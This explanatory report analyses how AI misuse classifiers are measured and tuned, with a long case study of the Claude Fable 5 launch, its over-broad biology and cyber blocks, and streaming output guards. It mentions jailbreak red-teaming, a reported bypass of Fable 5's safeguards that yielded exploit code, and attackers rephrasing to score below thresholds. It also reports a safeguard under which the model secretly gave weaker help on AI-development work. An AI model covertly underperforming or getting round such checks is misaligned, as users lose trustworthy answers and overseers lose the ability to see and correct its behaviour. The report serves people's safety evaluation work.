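### Why red-team recall is a different quantity

Companies usually report recall on attacks they commissioned or generated, because these provide many harmful exchanges. The 95% figure from Sharma and colleagues comes from 5,681 generated jailbreak attempts. The margin of error for a sample that large is well under one percentage point, but all the attempts target the same ten chemical weapons questions.

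Results can depend heavily on which questions are used. In an earlier exercise with human attackers, the same researchers found that only four jailbreak reports got a substantial answer to the hardest of ten questions, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. That exercise also tested a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. We can infer little from its resistance to attack about a system with a usable threshold, because recall and the false positive rate must be measured at the same threshold.

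Real misuse could be easier to catch than red-team attacks, because some people will ask a harmful question plainly, or harder, because others will have more time and skill than bounty hunters. In the bounty programme for their two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues found no single jailbreak that got the system to answer every target question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Red-team results are therefore better for comparing two systems under the same attacks than for estimating what share of live misuse either one catches.

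### Estimating the base rate

With estimates of recall and the false positive rate, an operator can try to work back from the flag rate to the base rate. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the earlier formula for the flag rate becomes:

flag rate = f + (r − f)π

Solving for π gives:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Dobi and colleagues take this formula from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for disease screening. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the flag rate and scales up the remainder to allow for misses. In the earlier table of 10,000 exchanges, the flag rate was 0.4%, f was 0.32% and r was 80%, so the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.1%.

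The formula fails when harm is so rare that the uncertainty in f exceeds π. Suppose the flag rate is 0.05%, recall is 95% and the true base rate is 1 in a million. Nearly all flags are then false, and f is only about 0.0001 percentage points below the flag rate. After testing 770,000 harmless exchanges, the operator knows f to within about 0.005 percentage points, so the uncertainty in π is about 53 in a million, more than 50 times the true base rate. If the measured f is above the flag rate, the estimated base rate is negative.

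Reducing the uncertainty to the size of π would take about 2 billion exchanges known to be harmless. An operator can't save effort by treating random traffic as harmless, because the measured f would then equal the flag rate and the formula would always return zero. At a base rate of 1%, the same uncertainty of 53 in a million would hardly matter.

For very rare harm, it is better to label the flags and use precision:

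π = flag rate × precision / r

Reviewers who labelled 50,000 flags in the example would find about 95 harmful exchanges, enough to estimate precision to within about a fifth if they made almost no mistakes. Multiplying the flag rate by precision gives the share of traffic that the classifier correctly flagged, which is a lower limit on the base rate. Estimating the base rate itself also requires knowing the classifier's recall.

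Without any labels, the flag rate can provide only an upper limit. Correct flags cannot outnumber all flags, so rπ is at most the flag rate:

π ≤ flag rate / r

At a flag rate of 0.05%, this gives the earlier limit of about 1 in 1,900 if recall is 95%, but the limit rises to 1 in 1,000 if recall is 50%, and to about 1 in 60 if recall is 3%, the low end of the example above. A low flag rate is therefore reassuring only if recall is known to be high.

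### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is unusual in reporting base rates for rare events in a company's own traffic, though the events are signs of mental distress, not misuse.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
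| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The definitions also differ in the second row, where the user figure covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit indicators.

At the mid-2025 level of just over 700 million weekly users, 0.15% would be about a million people a week. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. For example, by the formula above, if 0.01% of messages truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would roughly double the apparent share unless the company corrected for it. OpenAI gives neither error margins nor the detector's error rates, so the figures are best read as rough magnitudes.

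What counts as an error can also be uncertain. Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable. They were rating responses, not looking for signs of distress, but a similar rate of disagreement over distress labels would be far larger than a base rate of 0.01%.

### Comparing Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic has published five refusal rates for its weapons classifiers. They do not all measure the same thing, so the apparent fall from 0.38% to 0.05% may partly reflect differences in what was measured.

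| System | Published rate | What it measures | How Anthropic set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | 0.38 points | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations | Limits on WildChat and OR-Bench |
| Rebuilt version of the old pair | 0.073% | Refused queries | 0.1% on WildChat |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Refused queries | 0.1% on WildChat |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | Refused queries | 0.1% on WildChat for the second stage alone |
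| Final system | 0.050% | Flagged queries in shadow deployment | Not stated |

The first row comes from the 2025 paper and the other four from the January 2026 paper. WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench is a test set for over-refusal.

Switching from counting conversations to counting queries makes the improvement look larger than it is. The 2025 figure is also imprecise because it is based on only about 19 extra refusals, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

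Other differences make the improvement look smaller than it is. The 2025 policy covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 systems also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under a similarly broad policy, the 2025 method produced the 1.74% mentioned above. The 2025 figure also leaves out requests that the model would have refused anyway, whereas a flag rate can include them.

The drop of about a third from the rebuilt old pair to the final system is probably the fairest comparison, since both figures count queries. But the two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose users may have asked for different things. The measurement period is also unclear. Cunningham and colleagues describe a month of shadow deployment for the final system in the main text of their paper, but in an appendix they attribute all the refusal rates to the first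 week after deployment.

The final system refused more queries than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system, so refusal rates did not fall steadily. But it was much cheaper to run, and attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt.

The three systems with thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public dataset, refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live queries. WildChat therefore overstated live refusals by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, which is accurate enough for choosing a starting threshold but not for predicting how many users the classifier will affect.

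### Independent tests: the BELLS benchmark

Outsiders can't run a shadow deployment on a company's traffic, so they rely on fixed sets of prompts. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced one such set, BELLS. It has 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, from harassment to weapons of mass destruction.

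The researchers tested five specialised safety products and six general-purpose language models. They told each general model to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The table shows all five products and three of the general models.

| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
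| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 (general) | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary table appears to have the two detection headings swapped, so the order here follows the paper's breakdown by category. In that breakdown, LLM Guard catches almost no plain harmful prompts.

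All six general models scored higher overall than any of the products, under a formula that weights detection and avoiding false positives equally. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard flagged many jailbreaks but hardly any plainly worded harmful questions, partly because they were designed only to detect jailbreaks. NeMo, the best of the products, works by prompting a general model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because the researchers used it for the initial labelling.

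The BELLS false positive rates come from only 330 harmless prompts, too few to judge a system for a large chatbot. LLM Guard flagged none of them, which shows only that its rate is below about 0.9%, a limit 18 times the 0.05% in the example. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about five prompts and DeepSeek V3 about two, a difference that could easily be chance. BELLS also scores only single requests, not answers, so its results don't apply directly to output classifiers.

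*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, compares 33 systems from 17 developers, including newer models such as GPT-5.4. General models again tended to do better than dedicated detectors on jailbreaks, with higher median detection on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. The two best dedicated detectors outperformed the general models on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

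### Over-refusal test sets and hidden groups

Most of the harmless BELLS prompts are easy, such as a question about what "schadenfreude" means. Over-refusal test sets instead collect harmless prompts that look dangerous. Those in XSTest, for example, contain words that often appear in harmful requests. XSTest is still used, for example in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which reports fewer false positives for its safety classifier than for a rival called ARBITER.

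These sets are good at exposing classifiers that react to keywords, but they cannot predict a live false positive rate because their prompts are chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* likewise says that error rates on its deliberately hard safety tests are "not representative of average production traffic".

A model can also have a low refusal rate because it never refuses anything. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 leading models on biology prompts, some about ordinary drug targets and others about proteins linked to pathogens. It uses both the refusal rate and Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on the riskier prompts minus the rate on the benign ones. J is zero for a model that refuses everything and for a model that refuses nothing.

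Difficult test sets are most useful for finding groups of users whose high false positive rates are hidden by an average. Sharma and colleagues ran their 2025 classifiers on several kinds of chemistry question. The false positive rate was 1.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% on the much harder GPQA. On 1,000 real chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38-point increase for general traffic. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

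*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw nearly 100% refusals from Claude Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, so this is a refusal rate, not a false positive rate. For a biologist or security tester, though, it describes the service far better than an average over all users does.

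An operator can find such groups by measuring each one separately, but a random sample of all traffic will contain too few of their exchanges. Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 concerns virology. A sample of 770,000 would include only about 77 virology exchanges, and even if the classifier flagged none, the false positive rate for virologists could be almost 4%. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.05%, the operator would need 6,000 harmless virology exchanges with none flagged, and would have to search about 60 million exchanges by topic to find that many.

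## Setting the threshold, and what happened with Claude Fable 5

An operator who has measured the error rates at each threshold still has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### The cost rule

Take a single exchange, and let p be the probability that it is harmful, given its score. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. If the operator flags the exchange, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless. If the operator lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when:

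p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the operator doesn't have to put a dollar value on either. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the operator should flag every exchange with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

In the billion-exchange example, the classifier's precision is 0.19%, so it raises about 526 false alarms for each true catch. Flagging therefore does more good than harm on average only if one catch prevents more harm than about 526 false alarms cause. If each false alarm means ten seconds of rephrasing, 526 of them take up about an hour and a half, but if each takes ten minutes of a researcher's time, the total is eleven working days.

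How much a false alarm harms the user depends on what the system does after a flag. Anthropic's newer models use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request, and Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal. If a fallback is half as bad for the user as a refusal, the rule roughly halves the threshold, which justifies flagging more requests.

The p in the rule has to be a real probability, and a classifier's raw score usually isn't one. Suppose half the examples in a training set are harmful, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 within that set. To convert these to live odds, the operator multiplies them by the odds of harm in live traffic and divides by the odds of harm in the training set. At a base rate of 1 in 1 million, odds of 9 to 1 become about 9 in 1 million, or 1 in 111,000. An operator who read the raw score as a probability would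 flag far too many outputs.

### The marginal flag

The ratio of 526 to 1 is an average over all flags, including those with very high scores. Moving the threshold slightly affects only the exchanges closest to it, which are the least likely of the flagged exchanges to be harmful. The table below uses invented numbers to split the flags in the example into three bands.

| Score band | True flags | False flags | False flags per true flag |
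|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 50,000 | 63 |
| Middle | 130 | 150,000 | 1,154 |
| Low | 20 | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| All flags | 950 | 500,000 | 526 |

Suppose the operator would accept 2,000 false alarms for one catch. The flags as a whole easily meet that standard, but those in the low band do not. Its 20 catches justify only 40,000 false alarms, and it produces 300,000, so the operator should raise the threshold to exclude it. Recall would fall from 95% to 93%, and false alarms would fall by 60%. The middle band is worth keeping, because its 130 catches justify 260,000 false alarms and it produces 150,000.

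Judging by the average can also lead an operator to abandon a useful classifier. If a catch were worth only 100 false alarms, the flags as a whole would not be worth their false alarms, but those in the high band would be.

The same comparison works with rates. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the expected cost per exchange is π(1 − r)C_FN + (1 − π)f × C_FP. Lowering the threshold raises both r and f, and it pays as long as:

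rise in r / rise in f > (1 − π)/π × C_FP/C_FN

At a base rate of 1 in 1 million, with a catch worth 2,000 false alarms, the right-hand side is about 500. Each extra 0.01 percentage points of false positives must therefore come with at least 5 more points of recall. The low band adds 0.03 points of false positives but only 2 points of recall, when it would need to add 15.

### False positive budgets

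Many operators use a false positive budget so that they don't have to quantify the harm of a miss. They decide what share of harmless traffic they are willing to flag, then catch as much harmful traffic as they can within that limit. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they set several systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how well each resisted attack.

Under either method, the operator flags the highest-scoring exchanges first. The methods differ only in where the operator stops. With a budget of 0.02%, the operator in the table would stop after the middle band, as under the cost rule. A budget of 0.05% would also include the low band, which makes sense only if a catch is worth at least 15,000 false alarms. Setting a budget therefore implies how many false alarms the company would accept to avoid one miss, even if nobody there has written that number down.

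Budgets have practical advantages. A company can measure the false positive rate before launch on traffic it already has. The cost rule also requires the base rate, which may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more when harm is rare. Budgets also make it easy to compare versions, because if two classifiers flag the same share of harmless traffic, the one with higher recall is better whatever the value of C_FN. A product team can picture what a budget of 0.05% means for users, while few people could defend a particular figure for C_FN.

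A fixed false-alarm budget doesn't account for how dangerous the model is. If a new model can help an attacker much more than the last one could, a miss can do more harm, and the operator should accept more false alarms. A single budget also doesn't control which users get the false alarms. If virologists send fewer than 1 in 2,000 exchanges, a classifier could block all of theirs and stay within a 0.05% budget.

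### Why the cost of a miss is hard to set

The cost rule gives little guidance when the possible loss is a catastrophe, because the threshold then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of 1,000. Suppose a false alarm costs a user 10 cents, and a missed exchange might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance that it does so is 1 in 1 billion, a miss costs $1,000 on average, as much as 10,000 false alarms. The threshold for p is then 1 in 10,000, and the operator can run a light filter. If the chance is 1 in 1 million, a miss costs $1 million, as much as 10 million false alarms, and the threshold drops to 1 in 10 million. That is below the assumed base rate of 1 in 1 million, so even an exchange that looked average would exceed it. The operator would have to block nearly everything, which amounts to not releasing the model.

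Attackers also respond to the threshold. After a company sets it using last month's traffic, attackers can look for wording that scores just below it, or simply retry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed about half the time, so a single catch may prevent less harm than it seems to. Blocking a band of scores that contains almost no true catches may still be useful, because attackers may avoid that band only as long as the classifier blocks it.

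Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a similar reason for deliberately blocking a safety margin of probably innocent requests. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour. If the margin is wide, such a jailbreak may unblock only requests within the margin and nothing dangerous. Counting true and false flags within the margin would not measure this benefit.

A miss may also give an attacker little real help. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that measures how much each one adds to the tools an attacker already has. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, whatever else it does. One of the company's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, a jailbroken model that found it then would have received a higher rating than one that finds it today, which gets a zero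 because every scanner detects it. A miss therefore does less harm as other tools improve, and a threshold that suited a model at launch may be too strict a few months later.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

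Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it launched Fable 5 with most biology and chemistry requests going to Opus 4.8. It said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

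Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure alone doesn't show how strict the safeguards were. In the earlier example, a flag rate of only 0.05% per exchange affected about 5% of 100-exchange sessions. The average also includes sessions from people who never ask about biology or security.

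In tests by The Verge, described in Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), Fable 5 would not explain mitochondria, hay fever, asthma drugs or how mRNA vaccines work. It answered questions about DNA and cancer and described the use of chlorine as a chemical weapon, but would not discuss sarin. Anthropic's spokesperson, Paruul Maheshwary, told The Verge that the company had knowingly made the safeguards too conservative to avoid delaying the release further.

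*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test, measured false alarms by running 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam set, 15 from each of eight subjects, through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
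| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions. With so few questions, the gap between high-school biology and virology could also be chance. But the classifier blocked 15 questions out of 15, including one about natural selection in giraffes, so it was very likely blocking more than 80% of questions like these.

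Blocks also disrupted work more in some products than in others. In this test, Claude Code returned an error instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. When several AI agents are working on a job together, one such error can stop all of them.

Anthropic calls many such blocks false positives, but most of them were over-refusals in which the classifier correctly applied the launch policy. A more accurate classifier trained on the same policy would have blocked most of these questions too.

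The immunologist Derya Unutmaz also complained that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Security specialists and developers reported many false positives too, though the article gives no count. These reports are compatible with the MMLU test, in which none of the 15 computer security questions was blocked. Exam questions test knowledge, whereas the cyber classifiers mainly target practical work such as writing exploits. With only 15 questions, the true block rate for such questions could also be as high as 18%.

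Some of the strictness may have eased quickly. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article.

### The reversal on hidden safeguards

Under one of the launch safeguards, Fable 5 deliberately gave less effective help when it detected work on cutting-edge language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, and did not tell the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

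The reaction was hostile, including from people who usually sided with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can include AI development, which the safeguard would weaken. Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology and security requests do.

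The company also warned that users might see more false positives because of its work on the classifiers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation to developers that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let it launch quickly with "very few false positives". It did not estimate how many more false positives a visible safeguard would cause.

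This reasoning is plausible. Someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it passes, and the company may have to block a wider range of requests to compensate. But hiding a block makes each false alarm more harmful. A user who doesn't know an answer was weakened may rely on it instead of rephrasing the question or using another tool, as they could after a visible fallback. Outsiders also had no good way to check the claim of very few false positives, because affected users could not tell when the safeguard had intervened.

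### Redeployment in July

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

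By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how much more often. The 99% figure is recall against that one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

According to Anthropic, this miss gave attackers very little, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. On those facts alone, the cost rule gives little reason to interrupt ordinary programmers more often. But the bypass hurt Anthropic and its customers far more than it helped attackers, since it led to 19 days without the model. A company in that position would probably count the risk of another suspension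 as part of the cost of a miss.

Users began complaining about blocked biology questions again as soon as the model returned. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes screenshots of blocked questions, including one from Unutmaz about the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice shown to users called the safeguards "intentionally broad right now" and said this let Anthropic offer Mythos-level capabilities sooner. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

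### Retraining in August and later releases

On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe the exempt, harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now went through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

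If the new classifier still catches every dual-use or harmful request that the old one caught, and the mix of traffic is the same, all those requests must fit within the 15% of fallbacks that remain. In that case, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch involved requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable.

Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the new cyber safeguards than from the previous ones. Part of the reduction came from allowing searches for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models. The earlier safeguards presumably included the July classifier, which had increased false alarms in coding, so some of the 60% reduction may only have reversed that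 increase.

Anthropic's announcement also describes the cyber change as 60% fewer false positives. Both descriptions can be right only if nearly all interventions were false positives or if correct interventions also fell by about 60%. The 85% figure for biology is similarly ambiguous. In August it applied to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

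The release also gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. When a safeguard intervened, an Opus model took over the task, which Anthropic says probably lowered Fable's score. The gap equals about one in twelve of the tasks Mythos completed. Some of the gap may be due to chance, and some of the blocked tasks may be ones the policy is meant to block.

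Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1. The published figures don't establish whether both reductions covered the same kind of traffic. If they did, cyber blocks would have fallen by 82% since the version before 5.1.

### Threshold, policy or classifier

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, narrowing the policy or building a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Users see the same result in each case, but the effect on safety can differ. In the invented figures below, which start from the billion-exchange example, each method cuts the number of flags by about 60%.

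| Change | Harmful under the policy | Caught | False flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 95% |
| Higher threshold | 1,000 | 930 | 200,000 | 93% |
| Narrower policy | 900 | 855 | 200,000 | 95% |
| Better classifier | 1,000 | 950 | 200,000 | 95% |

Raising the threshold lets through 20 more harmful exchanges. Narrowing the policy leaves recall at 95%, but only because 100 exchanges no longer count as harmful. The classifier used to stop 95 of those and now lets them pass. That may be right if those exchanges give attackers little help, but recall can't show whether they do. Only the better classifier reduces false alarms without letting anything more through.

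Anthropic's changes combined these methods. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology policy and a wide safety margin. In August, Anthropic changed the policy and retrained the classifier, and its diagram shows the boundary moving to allow more requests. When the company redeployed Fable 5 in July, it still aimed to block users from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. In September, it redrew the cyber policy to allow Fable 5.1 to be used to find vulnerabilities, so some flags that would have been correct in July would have been mistakes in September. Anthropic has not said how much of each reduction came from the policy and how much from a more accurate classifier.

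The announcements also don't give recall before and after each change. In August Anthropic said only that the new biology classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. For Fable 5 it reported that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak (one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. For Fable 5.1 it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. These results suggest that both versions were hard to break, but they can't show whether one catches a smaller share of harmful requests than the other.

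The missing figure matters most for the August change. A classifier that blocks almost all biology will rarely miss a plainly worded request for help with a biological weapon, so its recall on such requests was probably close to 100%. Narrowing it could hardly raise that recall and might lower it. Suppose the update removed 850,000 fallbacks and a miss does as much harm as 100,000 false alarms. The change would then be worthwhile only if it caused eight or fewer extra misses. To judge it, an outsider would need the recall of both versions on the same set of harmful requests and a rough estimate of how many such requests arrive.

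### Whether to launch early with a wide margin

Anthropic's main argument for launching when it did is that waiting would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so users in those sessions got the full benefit of the new model. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got an answer from the best model Anthropic would have offered if it had held Fable 5 back. The company believed that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. If that is right, a miss could be catastrophic while most false alarms were only annoying, so even a very wide margin can pass the cost rule.

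Launching also gave Anthropic data. The company required all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, partly to help it find and reduce false positives. It released the replacement biology classifier 59 days after launch.

The comparison with a delayed launch is strong for someone asking a single question in a chat window, but weaker for someone whose long task stops halfway, which The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* says happened to some users. That person may lose hours of work that an older model would have finished. Opus 4.8, the control in the MMLU test, answered every question on which Fable 5 stopped with an error.

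Critics can also point out that many of the blocks made nobody safer. Explaining mitochondria doesn't help a weapons developer, and Opus 4.8 would explain them anyway. Missing such a question does almost no harm, so the cost rule can't justify a flag once the operator knows what the question is. The best defence is that Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably tell schoolwork from dangerous research, especially when attackers disguise their research as schoolwork. That defence is reasonable for requests near the boundary but hard to apply to a question about giraffes. Exempting a short list of school topics might have prevented some of the most absurd blocks at little risk, though attackers would have tried to exploit any exemption.

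The broader criticism is that Anthropic's best model was least usable in biology and medicine, the area where the company said AI could do the most good. Verified-access programmes could eventually help professional researchers, but at launch Anthropic planned to admit only a small number of them. Some critics also saw commercial motives. Ball argued that the hidden limits on AI development strengthened the case that safety talk protects the leading companies' position. That objection applies much less to the biology safeguards, which restricted Anthropic's own customers without obviously hurting its competitors.

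OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra while it strengthened the safeguards. It had judged the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, warned that users would still face more friction at launch than the company ultimately intended. The checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Some of these interruptions would come from a separate monitor that watches for unauthorised actions by the model itself. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users might be able to review an action that this monitor had paused, but a task running through the API would stop.

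OpenAI also acknowledged that restricting Astra's security abilities would prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company's announcement did not estimate how often the checks would be wrong, but it described refusing a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The cost rule supports this if the risk assessment is sound. If harmful requests are ten times as common among those accounts, the same score implies roughly ten times the odds of harm, so a request that should be allowed from an ordinary user may be worth blocking from one of them.

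## Checking an answer while it is still being written

The threshold calculations so far assumed one score for each finished exchange. But chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An operator who checks only the whole answer gets the best evidence but makes the user wait. A streaming check, which runs on the partial answer, avoids the wait but has to classify text whose meaning is incomplete. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a developer's technical report on its own streaming guard, gives the example of an answer that begins with what someone would need to synthesise a compound and could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Mistakes are also hard to undo because, as *SentGuard* (2026) points out, flagging text as unsafe later cannot withdraw it from a user who has already seen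 it.

### Buffers and check frequency

The operator has to choose how often to check and whether to hold text in a buffer until it passes. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, an answer is 500 tokens long, each check takes 10 milliseconds, and the guard detects harm only after reading 20 harmful tokens.

| Method | Checks | First text appears after | Most harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
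| Hold the whole answer | 1 | 10 seconds | 0 |
| Hold each block of 25 tokens until it passes | 20 | 0.5 seconds | 19 |
| Show text at once, check every 25 tokens | 20 | 0.02 seconds | 44 |
| Show text at once, check every token | 500 | 0.02 seconds | 20 |
| Check every token, show text 20 tokens late | 500 | 0.4 seconds | 0 |

Holding back text in blocks until it has been checked can still let harmful text through. If the harm starts near the end of a block, the guard has read fewer than 20 harmful tokens when it decides, so it releases them. A rolling buffer, which always holds back the latest 20 tokens, prevents this and adds less than half a second of delay. Checking more often helps only up to a point, because the guard still needs enough text to recognise the harm.

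*SentGuard* buffers output and releases only the sentence chunks that have passed, but acknowledges that this does not eliminate all exposure. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for operators who can't tolerate any leak on the most severe policies.

A guard that checks every token has to keep up with the model, which at 50 tokens a second produces a new token every 20 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports measured times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several streaming guards, which would be fast enough. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token for theirs, but that figure divides one 23.7-millisecond step among 64 answers checked at the same time. Each answer still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds, so this guard would fall behind unless it sometimes checked several tokens in one step.

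Guards designed for finished answers are poorly suited to frequent checks because they reprocess the whole text each time. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, simulated this by resubmitting the growing answer every 32 tokens. At that rate, checking a 512-token answer means processing 4,352 tokens, 8.5 times its length. The team's streaming version keeps its earlier calculations and processes each token once, so its running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer.

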